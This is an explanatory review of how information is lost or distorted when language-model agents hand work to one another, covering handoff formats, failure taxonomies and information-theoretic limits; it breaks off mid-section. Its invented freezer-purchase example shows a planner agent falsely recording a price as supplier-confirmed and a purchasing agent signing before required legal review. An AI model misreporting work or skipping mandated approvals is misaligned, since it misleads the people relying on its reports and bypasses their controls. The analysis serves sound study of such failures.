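# Information loss and distortion at handoffs between cooperating language-model agents

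## What a handoff between agents is and how it can fail

A large language model takes in text and produces the text that comes next. Its context is everything it takes in when it produces an output, from its instructions to the latest search result. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with instructions and usually tools, such as a web search or a command line. The model writes a tool call, the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model writes its next step from the longer context. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, defines agents more briefly as models "autonomously using tools in a loop".

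In many systems, an orchestrator agent divides a task among subagents, each of which carries out one part and reports back. OpenAI's documentation calls the orchestrator the "root agent", and LangChain's *Subagents*, a page on a toolkit for building agents, calls it the "supervisor". Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes an automated code review in which the orchestrator sends separate subagents to check security, test coverage, style and architecture, then combines their reports into one review.

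A handoff is the point where one agent's output becomes the basis for another agent's work. The sender writes a handoff message, which may be a summary, a brief, a report or a structured record, and the receiver works from it. The source record is everything the sender worked from: the original request, documents, tool outputs and history. Each handoff in a chain is called a hop. Software documentation often uses "handoff" more narrowly. LangChain credits OpenAI with coining the term for a tool call that transfers control from one agent to another, such as a sales agent. The broader sense also covers a subagent's report to its orchestrator, because the orchestrator acts on a message about the work and usually never sees the work itself.

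### Why systems split work among agents

The first reason is that every model has a maximum context size, and performance can suffer well before the text reaches it. Anthropic uses the term "context rot" for the tendency of models to recall information less accurately as their context grows. This happens partly because the models relate every token (a word or piece of a word) to every other, so n tokens give n² pairs. A subagent reads in its own context, which leaves more room in the orchestrator's. It may read tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. The summary saves space by omitting material, so it risks losing information the orchestrator needs.

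Splitting also saves time when the parts are independent. OpenAI's examples are exploring separate areas of a large codebase and investigating several possible causes of a failure at once. By default, its system lets three subagents run at the same time. Other systems split work to keep roles apart, so a research agent may have permission only to read, while another agent may edit files. *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, also recommends subagents for review, because a reviewer with a fresh context does not share the assumptions behind the work.

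The same guide advises against subagents for sequential work in which every step relies on the complete results of the earlier ones. OpenAI also recommends a single agent when each step depends directly on the one before. Many business processes work this way, with a plan based on research and actions based on the plan, but people still divide them among agents to keep roles and permissions separate.

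### The forms a handoff can take

The most complete handoff passes on the full history. *Multi Agent*, a guide to the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, describes this as the default when one agent hands over to another. The receiver sees the whole conversation, except for system messages, and adds its own messages to it. System messages set out an agent's role, and the handoff omits them because one agent's instructions can confuse another. With the full history, the receiver can check any claim against the tool output that produced it, but it still cannot see a document that the sender never opened or a consideration that never reached the transcript. Passing on the full history also uses more tokens and, as LangChain warns, may confuse the receiver with another agent's irrelevant reasoning.

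Agents can share the full history in one direction but not the other. Claude Code offers a "fork", a subagent that starts with the parent's entire conversation. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the fork's tool calls stay out of the parent's context and only its final result comes back.

A filtered history keeps some of the original messages and drops the rest. The UK AISI framework has one filter that removes tool calls and another that passes on only an agent's last message. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) uses a recent transcript, which keeps the end of the history in its original wording. The receiver gets the exact words of the messages that were kept, but it cannot see decisions made in the dropped ones. If the filter removes tool calls, the receiver sees conclusions without the evidence for them.

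With a free-text summary, the receiver depends on what the sender chooses to mention. An ordinary Claude Code subagent starts from a delegation message that the main agent writes, and does not see the conversation or the files the main agent has already read. The UK AISI framework has a similar mode in which an agent works as a tool, receiving a single string of text and returning its last message. If a caveat is missing from a summary, the receiver cannot tell from the summary whether the sender cut it or it never existed. Anthropic also notes that a detail may turn out to matter only after the summary has omitted it.

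A structured record replaces free prose with fixed fields. *Handoff Debt* (2026), a paper on coding agents that take over interrupted tasks, gives an example. One part of the record lists facts about the state of the work, such as the changed files and the latest test command. Another holds the previous agent's notes under headings for work completed, evidence observed, remaining uncertainty and recommended next action. The receiver can find each item in a set place and can see when a field is empty. However, the record omits anything the format has no field for, and a field filled in by a model is still that model's account of events.

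The last form is a pointer, which is a file path, stored query or link that the receiver can open when it needs the contents. A pointer can give access to the whole source record while using almost no context. But the receiver sees only the name until it opens the file, and it needs both permission and a reason to do so. Claude Code stores subagent transcripts as separate files, for 30 days by default, but the main agent receives only the summary. In a variant that Anthropic calls shared state, all agents read from and write to a common store, and each entry serves as a handoff message for whichever agent reads it next.

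Real systems combine these forms. *MarkovSim* (2026) describes a system for long computer simulations in which one agent writes a problem specification and a second turns it into a simulation plan. Both documents follow a fixed format and refer to figures and data files by path. A third agent then executes the plan without seeing the specification. Showing it the specification too would be re-grounding, which means giving a later agent the original problem or source record along with the handoff message.

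Messages of the same form can also differ in what the sender did to the content. An agent can copy material word for word, condense it, or transform it into something new, as the second agent in *MarkovSim* does when it turns a specification into a plan. A structured record may contain copied values in one field and a heavily condensed judgement in another.

### An invented example: the supplier quote

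The following case is invented. A company wants a walk-in freezer and gives the purchase to three agents: a researcher, a planner and a purchasing agent. The researcher reads a supplier's price list and the company's purchasing rules, and sends the planner this note:

> Polar Works quotes $40,000 for the freezer, excluding installation. The figure comes from its price list, and the supplier has not confirmed it for this order. The quote expires on 30 June. Under company rules, no one may sign before legal review.

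The planner condenses the note into a record in JSON, a common text format that pairs names with values, and sends it to the purchasing agent:

```json
{
  "supplier": "Polar Works",
  "installed_price_usd": 40000,
  "price_check": "confirmed_with_supplier",
  "legal_review": "recommended",
  "next_action": "sign_order"
}
```

The purchasing agent sees only this record. On 2 July it acts and reports:

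> Signed the order with Polar Works at the confirmed price of $40,000, installation included. Suggested that the legal team look over the contract when convenient.

The company now has a signed contract that no lawyer has read. The supplier no longer has to honour the price, and the company has yet to receive a bill for installation.

The planner's record contains four kinds of loss. The expiry date is an omission, an item in the source record that is absent from the message. The rule about legal review is a weakening, an item that is still there but has lost force, so that a requirement now reads as advice. The price is an alteration, an item that arrives with a changed value, scope or relation to other items. The number 40,000 is still correct, but the field name attaches it to a freezer with installation. No agent contacted the supplier, so the entry "confirmed_with_supplier" is a misreport,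 a statement about completed work that the source record contradicts or does not support.

Some of these losses are easier for the receiver to notice than others. A careful purchasing agent might know that quotes usually expire and ask for the expiry date. But nothing in the record would prompt it to question the installed price or the confirmation, since both fields hold definite, plausible answers.

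Fidelity is the share of checkable items in the source record that a reader can correctly recover from the handoff message. Suppose an evaluator counts five items in the researcher's note (the figure, the exclusion of installation, the lack of confirmation, the expiry date and the legal rule on signing). A reader can recover only the figure from the message, so fidelity is 1/5. If the evaluator also counts the supplier's name, which the message includes, fidelity rises to 2/6. The measure therefore depends on how the evaluator divides up the record, and unless the items are weighted, the supplier's name counts as much as the rule on signing.

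It also depends on which record the evaluator uses. The purchasing agent's statements about price and confirmation agree with the message it received but contradict the researcher's note. An evaluator who checked them only against the message would find no error.

### Why a format check misses these errors

Suppose the company's software checks the planner's record against a schema before passing it on. A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields and values that a record may contain. Google's *Structured outputs*, a documentation page for its Gemini models, lists the usual constraints: the type of a value, required fields, permitted strings, a minimum and maximum for numbers, and the format of a date. An invented schema for the purchase might treat the record as follows.

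| Field | Rule in the schema | Result | Researcher's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| installed_price_usd | required; a number from 0 to 50,000 | pass | $40,000 without installation |
| price_check | required; "confirmed_with_supplier" or "unconfirmed" | pass | unconfirmed |
| legal_review | required; "required", "recommended" or "not_needed" | pass | required before signing |
| valid_until | optional; a date if present | pass, though absent | 30 June |

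The message passes every rule, and the software has made no mistake. A format check computes its verdict, V(m, S), from the message m and the schema S. Whether the message is faithful depends on m and the source record R. Since R is not an input to V, the verdict is the same whatever R contains. If, in a second purchase, the supplier really did confirm a price of $40,000 with installation and set no expiry date, and the company only recommended legal review, the planner could send exactly the same message. It would be true this time, and the check would pass it just as it passed the false one.

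A stricter schema helps in some cases. If the designer removes "recommended" from the permitted values, the planner can no longer choose it, but "not_needed" would still pass validation. If the expiry date becomes a required field, the planner has to supply a date, but the schema would accept either 31 July or 30 June. Such rules can expose a gap or rule out a vague answer, but they cannot establish that the answer is right.

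Format checks are still useful. A program that expects a number will fail if it receives a paragraph, and Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) presents guaranteed adherence to a schema as a way to pass one agent's output directly to another without a translation step. In its documentation, Google also tells developers to validate the values and prepare for "schema-compliant but semantically incorrect outputs". Security filters can also miss false content. Anthropic describes a scan of each subagent's final report for text that imitates system messages or mentions permission settings. The scan looks for patterns in the wording, so a false claim in ordinary prose would not trigger it.

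### Where the failure can occur

The unreviewed signature could have come about in other ways, and the remedy depends on which one occurred.

A handoff can omit information because the sender never had it. If the researcher had not opened the purchasing rules, its note could not have mentioned legal review, and better note-writing would not have helped. Such gaps can arise when the task is assigned. Two of Claude Code's built-in subagents start without the project's standing instruction files, and Anthropic advises users to restate any rule that a subagent needs, such as an instruction to ignore a certain directory, when they ask Claude to delegate.

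In the freezer example, the planner had the full note in its context but did not pass on the missing information. According to LangChain, a common version of this failure is that a subagent searches or reasons but leaves the results out of its final message, the only part the supervisor sees. An orchestrator can also fail to relay what it has received. In Anthropic's code review, the security subagent may find a flaw that bears on the architecture subagent's analysis. The orchestrator must then recognise the connection and forward the finding.

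Or the receiver may get the information and not use it. The planner's record could have included a clear ban on signing before legal review, and the purchasing agent could have signed anyway. Li and colleagues test for this distinction. In one type of task, an agent updates the address on a customer's order before the handoff. They check whether the receiver reports the update as done and, separately, whether it repeats the update. A receiver could report the update correctly and still repeat it.

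An observer who sees only the final action cannot tell these cases apart. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) separates the stages experimentally. A reviewer with the full context identifies what blocks a request, a second step writes the handoff, and a separate executor chooses an action without access to the full policy record. The experimenters record each stage's output, so they can see where a requirement disappeared. Developers of deployed systems may have less information. In OpenAI's multi-agent interface, the developer's application receives messages between agents in encrypted form, so developers can see the author and recipient but not the wording.

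## How much multi-agent failure is traced to communication

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) labels what went wrong in the records of many runs, sorting the failures into 14 types and three categories. About a third of the labels fall in the category for failures between agents, but less than 2% are for the type in which an agent had information and did not pass it on. The one-third figure is therefore not the share of failures that come from lost information, though readers often take it that way.

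### How the researchers built the taxonomy

The paper's numbers differ between versions. Those below are from the second version (April 2025) unless dated October 2025 (the third version).

Cemri and colleagues collected more than 200 traces, averaging over 15,000 lines each, from seven open-source systems. A trace is the full log of a run, including the agents' messages and tool outputs. Two of the systems, MetaGPT and ChatDev, simulate software companies in which agents take roles such as designer and tester. HyperAgent has a planner that directs agents to search, edit and run code. In AppWorld, a supervisor directs agents that each operate one application, such as Gmail or Spotify. AG2 is a general toolkit for building agents, and Magentic-One and OpenManus are general-purpose systems. In tests of six of the systems with GPT-4o and Claude 3, failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%, but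 the benchmarks were too different for these rates to be compared.

The annotators began without a fixed list of failures. They read more than 150 traces from five of the systems, wrote labels as they went, and compared and merged the labels until new traces produced no new types. This took each annotator over 20 hours. Three of them then tested whether they could apply the labels consistently, using Cohen's kappa:

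κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of decisions on which two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the first five traces, the annotators scored 0.24. They rewrote, split and merged the definitions, then scored 0.92 on five new traces and 0.84 on five more. The paper's headline figure of 0.88 equals the average of the last two rounds, so it appears to describe agreement on ten traces. On Magentic-One and OpenManus, which the annotators had set aside, they scored 0.79 without changing the labels further.

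To label the remaining traces, the researchers gave OpenAI's o1 model the definitions and some examples. Its labels agreed with the human labels from the third round with a kappa of 0.77. It found 77% of the labels the humans had assigned, and about 83% of its own labels were correct.

Specification issues are the largest of the three categories, with 41.77% of the labels. This category covers flaws in a system's design and instructions, and includes step repetition, the most common failure overall at 17.14%. Inter-agent misalignment accounts for 36.94% of the labels. Task verification accounts for 21.30% and covers agents that stop too early or check the result badly.

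### What inter-agent misalignment contains

The category has six failure modes.

| Failure mode | What the agent does | April 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-action mismatch | Acts differently from what its own reasoning called for | 13.98% | 13.2% |
| Fail to ask for clarification | Proceeds on an assumption when information is unclear or missing | 11.65% | 6.8% |
| Task derailment | Drifts away from the assigned task | 7.15% | 7.4% |
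| Conversation reset | Restarts the dialogue without good reason | 2.33% | 2.2% |
| Information withholding | Has information that another agent needs and does not share it | 1.66% | 0.85% |
| Ignored other agent's input | Disregards what another agent has told it | 0.17% | 1.9% |
| Whole category | | 36.94% | 32.3% |

In the April version, withholding makes up 1.66 of the category's 36.94 percentage points, or about one label in 22. In the October version, it makes up about one in 38. The largest mode, reasoning-action mismatch, can occur within a single agent, without a handoff. This mode and task derailment together make up more than half of the category.

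The underlying counts are also small. The April percentages all fit a total of 601 labels, which would mean ten labels for withholding information and one for ignoring input. The judge missed nearly a quarter of the labels that humans assigned, so ten cases cannot give a precise rate.

One of the withholding cases comes from AppWorld. The supervisor told a phone agent to log in with an email address as the username. The phone agent opened the application's documentation, which specified that the username was the account's phone number. It tried the email address anyway, and the login failed. It then told the supervisor that the credentials were incorrect and asked for the right ones, without mentioning the phone number. The supervisor did not ask what was wrong with the credentials, and the logins kept failing. Like the missing expiry date in the freezer purchase, this was an omission.

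Other modes can also involve lost information. Cemri and colleagues note that information may be missing because an agent withheld it, an agent ignored its input, the context was too long or the system mismanaged the context. Context mismanagement has its own mode, loss of conversation history (3.33%), in the specification category. Withholding, loss of conversation history, resets, ignored input and failures to ask for clarification total 19.14%. This is a generous upper figure for labels that might involve lost information, since an agent can also fail to ask about a task that was vague from the start.

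Even that total leaves out some kinds of loss, because none of the 14 modes describes a message whose content changed between agents. If a requirement arrived as a suggestion, or a price with the wrong scope, an annotator would have to label the consequence, perhaps as a failure to follow the task specification. The labels also don't record what the sender did to the content. Agents in the simulated software companies transform what they receive, for example by turning a design into code, while those in AppWorld exchange short instructions and replies.

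### How the figures change in retelling

Later papers often describe the category as if it measured lost messages. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes it as communication breakdowns, conflicting objectives and coordination failures. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches it to "the handoffs between agents". A reader who combined either description with the category's share would conclude that handoffs cause a third of all failures. The meanings of individual modes shift too. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the withholding mode's number to agents that settle on different interpretations of the same target, though it says the match is approximate.

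The taxonomy has also changed. An earlier workshop version, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, had 18 modes in four categories. The first failure shares for the 14-mode version were 37.17%, 31.41% and 31.41%, and a diagram in the April paper still shows them. Gradient Flow's *Why Your Multi-Agent AI Keeps Failing* quotes figures from this older set. Pan (2025), in *Why Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail (and How to Build Ones That Don't)*, combines the later dataset's 1,642 traces with a claim that 79% of failures come from specification and coordination, which fits the April shares. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (June 2026) still cites the April shares.

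*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the taxonomy to newer models and presents overall shares as rates in its own traces. These shares match those from October 2025, so they are not a second measurement.

### What a share of labels can show

These percentages are based on labels that annotators and a judge assigned to traces from the systems and models the researchers chose, so they reflect the kinds of failure visible in those traces. GPT-4o and Claude 3 are now old models, and agents built on current ones may fail in different proportions.

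People reading a trace can't label a loss they don't notice. To record withholding, a reader must see that one agent had a fact, that its message left the fact out and that another agent needed it. This was easy in the AppWorld case because the login kept failing. If the receiver had filled the gap with a plausible guess, nothing in the trace would have drawn attention to the missing fact. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finish without any clear error signal. It also found that several judge models disagreed about the detailed causes of failure when given the same final responses and correct answers.

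A label also does not show that the labelled event caused the run to fail. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, agents using Gemini 3 Flash approved faulty output in 66% of failed runs, but also in 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%.

Changing a system and measuring the result gives better evidence of cause. Cemri and colleagues added a check of the high-level goal to ChatDev, keeping the model and user prompts the same, and its success rate rose by 15.6 percentage points. Clearer role descriptions added 9.4 points. They conclude that system design causes many failures that people might blame on the model. But neither experiment isolates the effect of information lost at a handoff.

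### Agents that never ask for what they lack

A team can also fail because no agent requests the information it needs. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied agents with private documents, tools and instructions. Each agent ran in its own isolated environment, so agents could share facts only through messages. The researchers recorded more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios, using Claude Code, Codex and Cursor with models as recent as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In 374 of the scenarios, the agents shared a goal, such as preparing a legal document from files held by different specialists. In the rest, their interests partly or wholly conflicted, and an agent might withhold information because it was instructed to.

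Software first tagged events in the traces, such as a message sent or a colleague never contacted. The researchers then grouped the behaviour into 20 failure modes and checked the important tags against logs of what each agent had done. The modes fall into four categories: finding and using other agents, keeping records consistent, verifying claims, and conduct.

Whether the lead agent contacted a colleague depended mostly on the wording of the task. The lead usually asked for a colleague's documents if the assignment named them, but otherwise it often worked without them, even though it could look up its colleagues in a directory. In one run, a lead agent reviewing a zoning report wrote that the ordinance excerpts "were not furnished". The only other agent had them, but the lead never asked for them and instead took the zoning standards from the report it was supposed to be checking. The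 finished document still scored 0.91 out of 1, so a count of failed outcomes could easily miss the case. A label for withheld information would not fit either, because the colleague received no request.

In another run, the omission occurred at the second hop. A coordinator handling a customer discount received a legal decision that approved the discount on conditions, including a renewal cap of 7%, but never forwarded it to the agent responsible for the customer record. The final record failed the checks on whether those terms had been applied.

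Shekkizhar and colleagues also include a mode called "scope distortion", in which a delegated task drops, narrows or broadens a constraint, such as a price ceiling or a required approval. This covers some of the weakening and alteration that the earlier taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues had no label for.

The agents sometimes redid each other's calculations, but the researchers found no case in which one checked another's factual claim against a source. This result depends partly on automated analysis of the traces, which may have missed examples. The researchers also say their evidence shows which failures occur but not how often, so the study has no figure to compare with the 1.66%.

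### Information that arrives but is not used

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied debates, in which several agents answer the same question and then revise their answers after reading one another's. Each debate lasted up to five rounds. In most tasks, the agents answered alone in the first round. In later rounds, they saw the others' answers, explanations and confidence scores. The agents received one another's contributions largely as written, so the study provides evidence about copied messages but little about summaries.

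The agents used open-weight models ranging in size from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-OSS-120B. They got 3,543 of 7,300 tasks wrong, and the researchers analysed the 3,211 failed debates that had lasted more than one round. Language models did most of the labelling. On a sample of 200 debates that people had also labelled, the automatic labels had an F1 score of 0.91 for broad categories and 0.84 for detailed ones. F1 accounts for both missed and wrong labels, and its maximum is 1.

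Failures of recovery or correction appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates, and failures of consensus or decision in 83.4%. These percentages overlap because a debate could have several labels. A recovery failure often meant that the agents did not adopt a right answer or useful correction that was available to them. Across all debates, agents who began with a correct minority answer changed the group's result in 5.8% of cases and failed to change it in 13.5%.

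Pitre and colleagues also labelled 500 successful debates and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Recovery failures appeared in 37% of the successful debates and 94% of a comparable set of failed ones, while reasoning errors were equally common in both. Errors in the communication category appeared in 34.6% of the successful debates but only 18.4% of the failed ones. The researchers attributed most of this gap to their labelling instructions. For successful debates, the prompt asked for any visible error, which brought in minor problems such as weakly challenged reasoning. For failed debates, it asked about the failure.

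The researchers also ran the same questions through setups that differed in only one respect. Letting agents retrieve evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two datasets that require combining several facts. Increasing the team from three agents to seven, by contrast, did not significantly reduce failures.

### Information that the software loses

An agent can write a perfect message that the surrounding program fails to deliver. Evidence of such faults comes from *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ur Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026), which examines problems that users and developers reported in 21 open-source projects. From 22,848 closed reports, a language model picked out 2,335 that seemed to concern multi-agent systems, and manual review reduced these to 944. Each remaining report was then assigned to one category.

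Communication issues make up only 2.6% of the reports, but problems with passing work or information between agents also appear in two larger categories. Orchestration and execution (22.0%) includes 62 coordination and handoff issues, and memory and state management (14.7%) includes 42 cases of lost context and 36 of inconsistent state. Those three groups alone total 140 reports, or 14.8% of all reports.

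Some of the reports describe failures to deliver information. A user of the Agno framework wrote that the team's shared context disappeared whenever work moved to the next agent. In Google's agent toolkit, the second agent often could not see items that the first had stored. A user of PraisonAI reported that agents kept working with the placeholder domain example.com and ignored the one specified for the task. A better summary would not have helped in the first two cases, because the software was supposed to pass the information on unchanged.

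Like the traces, the data miss problems that people don't notice. People are more likely to report a crash or an empty field than a missing caveat. Popular projects also attract more reports, and 13.2% of the 944 reports are requests for new features.

### Comparing the counts

The studies count different things, so their percentages cannot be combined or ranked.

| Study | What it counts | Closest measure of information lost between agents |
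|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues, April 2025 | Labels on traces | Withholding, 1.66% of labels |
| Shekkizhar and colleagues | Types of failure seen in recorded runs | Several types, with no overall rates |
| Pitre and colleagues | Failed debates, often with several labels each | None; failed recovery (94.9%) mostly concerns information that did arrive |
| Ur Rehman and colleagues | Problem reports, one category each | Handoff, lost-context and inconsistent-state issues, 14.8% of reports |

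The same terms also mean different things in different studies. In the debate study, "communication" failures include weak challenges to another agent's reasoning. In the study of software reports, "communication" is a small category that excludes most handoff problems. "Verification" in the 2025 taxonomy mainly concerns the team's final output, while Shekkizhar and colleagues use it for checking what another agent says.

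Across the studies, the receiving agent is often part of the problem. The AppWorld supervisor did not ask why the login had failed, the agents with private documents did not check one another's factual claims, and the debating agents often failed to use good corrections. A more complete handoff message would not fix all of these failures.

None of the studies counts successful handoffs, so their results can't be used to estimate how likely a particular handoff is to lose information. Controlled tests make that estimate possible because the experimenter decides which facts each agent holds and knows what every message needs to contain.

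## What a message must contain and why agents leave it out

An experimenter must know what a message needed to contain before measuring what the handoff lost. Information theory shows that a receiver that sees only the message cannot learn more about the right answer than the message preserves, however well it reasons. Agents also fail well within this limit, when senders leave out facts that would have fit or receivers misread messages that contain everything they need.

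### The data-processing inequality

Let Y be the correct answer to a task, C the sender's full context and M the handoff message. The sender writes M from C, so M can depend on Y only through C. Mutual information, written I(Y; C), measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. It is zero when C reveals nothing about Y. For any chain of this kind, the data-processing inequality holds:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

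Writing the message can preserve or lose information about the answer, but cannot add any. The receiver's reasoning cannot add any either, because it is one more step in the same chain.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply the inequality to messages between agents and derive a matching result for error rates. An agent with the full context could write the same message and answer from it as the receiver would, so its lowest achievable error rate is never higher than the receiver's. The receiver cannot reliably recover the context from the message, because different contexts can produce the same message.

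In the freezer example, the quote expired on 30 June, but the planner's record would have been identical if it had expired on 31 July. On 2 July, the purchasing agent therefore could not work out from the record whether the price was still valid.

A lost detail does harm only if it changes what the receiver should do. Heng (2026) proves in *Global Coherence* that an agent can always choose a valid action if and only if situations that look the same to it always share a valid action. If k situations look the same and each needs a different action, the best strategy succeeds with probability 1/k.

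Heng tested this with a log of several teams repeatedly changing and reverting a shared setting. A model had to identify the current version. It solved all 40 tasks when it could see the last event. Without that event, three different histories fitted the log equally well. Longer reasoning, reviewer roles and majority votes then produced scores between 12 and 17, none significantly better than chance. Adding one sentence that stated the missing event brought the score back to 40. Heng removed the event on purpose, so the result shows how an omission affects the answers but not how often agents leave such events out.

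### What the inequality does not imply

A short message can keep everything the task needs. A message is sufficient for a question if it keeps everything in the context that bears on the answer, and the two sides of the inequality are then equal. If the purchasing agent only has to decide whether to sign today, "do not sign" is sufficient, even though it omits almost all of the researcher's note.

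A message that is sufficient for one task may not be sufficient for the next. An agent that has to renegotiate a purchase, for example, would need to know the price, the expiry date and whether installation is included. A team of agents can also answer a question correctly and still hand on a poor record of the facts. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) divided medical and disaster-response facts among agents, then separately scored the team's answer to a question and its reconstruction of the underlying facts. Even when every fact was reliable, dividing them lowered the reconstruction score by about 34% relative to a system with the complete information. Accuracy on the question fell by only 6.9% in one setting and 12.4% in another.

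The inequality also does not show that a real model will do better with more text, because the proof compares the best possible use of the context with the best possible use of the message. Tran and Kiela represent a model's imperfect use of a long context as a degraded copy of that context. The inequality does not rank this copy against a well-written message, so a message that removes distracting material may help. *PACE* (2026) limits the argument against multi-agent systems to cases where both designs use the same total number of reasoning tokens and the single agent does not reason worse as its context grows.

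Finally, the limit applies only while the message is the receiver's sole source of information. It no longer applies once the receiver opens a file, questions the sender or runs its own search.

### Two honest reports that leave the answer unknown

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, distinguish three requirements for successful communication. Sufficiency means that the message format can preserve the information needed for the decision. Selection means that the sender identifies and sends the relevant evidence. Utilization means that the receiver draws the right conclusion from what it receives.

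Their simplest example concerns sufficiency. A customer ordered a type A or type B cable connector, and the warehouse delivered one of the two types, with all four combinations equally likely. One agent knows the ordered type, U₁, another knows the delivered type, U₂, and the team must decide whether they match. If the first agent sees that the customer ordered type A, it honestly reports a 50% chance of a match, because the delivered type is A with probability one half. It would report the same if the customer had ordered type B, and the second agent is in the same position. The team therefore receives two reports of 50% whether or not the connectors match.

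To measure the loss, Chu and Shen use log loss, a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Let Y be the outcome (match or no match), S the information that all agents share, U the private facts U₁ and U₂, and P* the pair of exact probability reports. The lowest average log loss achievable with some information Z is the conditional entropy H(Y | S, Z), the uncertainty about Y that remains once S and Z are known. The reporting loss is the extra uncertainty that remains when the team has the reports and not the facts:

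reporting loss = H(Y | S, P*) − H(Y | S, U)

The agents calculate their reports from S and U, so someone who already has S and U learns nothing more from P*. This means that H(Y | S, U) = H(Y | S, U, P*), and the difference becomes a conditional mutual information:

reporting loss = I(Y; U | S, P*)

In words, this is what the private facts could still tell someone who had already read the reports. In the connector example, the reports are always 50%, which leaves even odds:

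H(Y | S, P*) = −½ log ½ − ½ log ½ = log 2

The two connector types determine the answer, so H(Y | S, U) = 0. Therefore I(Y; U | S, P*) = log 2, or about 0.693 nats (one bit). An evenly balanced yes-or-no question has exactly one bit of uncertainty, so the reports have lost all the information about its answer.

Probability reports are not always so poor. Suppose three agents each read a sensor that detects a machine's state correctly 70% of the time, and the sensors' errors are independent. With even odds beforehand, one reading of "faulty" gives odds of 7 to 3. Three such reports give (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a 93% probability of a fault. The reader needs nothing else from the sensors. If all three agents have also seen the same inspection result, each report already includes it, and the reader must correct for counting it three times:

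joint odds = (O₁ × O₂ × O₃) / O_S²

Here O₁ to O₃ are the odds in the three reports, and O_S is the odds based on the shared information alone. In Chu and Shen's tests with two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, this formula recovered the exact probability for all 32 combinations of readings. The formula fails in the connector example because neither private fact is informative without the other.

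A larger version of the connector task added capacity and temperature requirements. The team answered 44 of 60 cases correctly from probability reports with each of three models. When software instead copied the underlying specifications to a final reader, the reader answered all 60 correctly. Both Qwen models had reported their probabilities exactly, so their errors came from the format, not from poor estimates. The score of 44 also overstates how useful the reports were. Only 18 of the 64 possible combinations in this task are compatible, so answering "incompatible" every time would be right for 72% of them, close to the team's 73%.

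A probability report converts the evidence into a number. In the factual tests, senders instead copied items of evidence into their messages, and could leave items out but not alter them.

### Asking before answering

A sender that does not know the receiver's question has to cover every question the receiver might have. Chu and Shen tested this with a repair manual. One agent held a table that gave a yes-or-no decision for each error code, and another knew which code had come up. If the table holder speaks first and must cover every code, its message has to grow in proportion to the size of the table. If the other agent first states the code, a 64-row table needs only six bits for the question and one for the reply.

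The researchers used 100 tables, half with 16 rows and half with 64, and limited the messages to 64 tokens in total. Neither size fit when written out row by row. When a fixed rule sent as many rows as possible without using the code, the Qwen models answered 74 of 100 cases correctly. The message had included the right row in only 29 of those cases, but guesses on a yes-or-no table are right about half the time. When the question came first, both models answered all 100 correctly. Both methods also scored 100 when the table holder knew the code from the start, so the benefit came from telling the table holder what to look for.

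Language models did worse than the fixed rule at filling the message. The rule sent seven rows. Qwen 27B sent 4.9 on average and included the right row in 19 cases, while Qwen 9B sent 2.8 and included it in 10. The instructions advised them to send at most five, which explains part of the shortfall. A similar limit caused errors in the larger connector task when agents spoke in turn. The prompt advised the first speaker to send at most two facts, although all three of its relevant facts would have fitted. With Qwen 27B, the temperature requirement was missing from 40 of 60 discussions, and the team answered 53 cases correctly.

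A more compact message removed the advantage of giving the sender the question first. Chu and Shen wrote the tables as hexadecimal digits, each standing for four yes-or-no entries, so a complete 64-row table and the code took no more than 33 tokens. Qwen 27B answered all 50 sampled cases correctly both with this message and when the question came first. The earlier gap therefore depended on the wordy format as well as on the sender not knowing the question.

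A complete message can still fail the last requirement, which is that the recipient uses it correctly. In one experiment, tables of 1,024 rows were compressed into messages of about 240 tokens, and Qwen 27B received every row and the code. It answered 22 of 25 cases correctly, then all 25 when the same prompts were rerun with eight times the reasoning allowance. Three errors are too few to estimate a general error rate, but the rerun shows that the messages contained the necessary information and the model had not used it properly the first time.

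Asking first also gave 25 correct answers with the 1,024-row tables, and delivered only 28 tokens. But it took three model calls, and total computation was about 42,600 tokens per case, compared with 5,100 for reading the full table. A shorter message can therefore take more computation to produce.

The receiver does have to ask, and a smaller model, Gemma-4-E4B, often didn't. It left out the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges, usually by sending a valid but empty message. It scored 35 out of 50 with the question first and 37 without it. It answered correctly in all 16 exchanges where both the code and the right row arrived.

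### Equally short reports can leave different work

A coordinator that can return to the source records does not need every report to contain enough information for a decision. In *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) ask what a short report should contain if the coordinator can read more later but incurs a penalty for doing so.

In one example, a service centre has 12 appointments and enough regular capacity for 11. Some appointments could go to an outside provider, but the provider is named only in that appointment's record. The coordinator needs the name of one available provider to complete the schedule. A specialist reads each record and may send back one yes-or-no answer, either to "Is provider X available?" or to "Is any provider available?"

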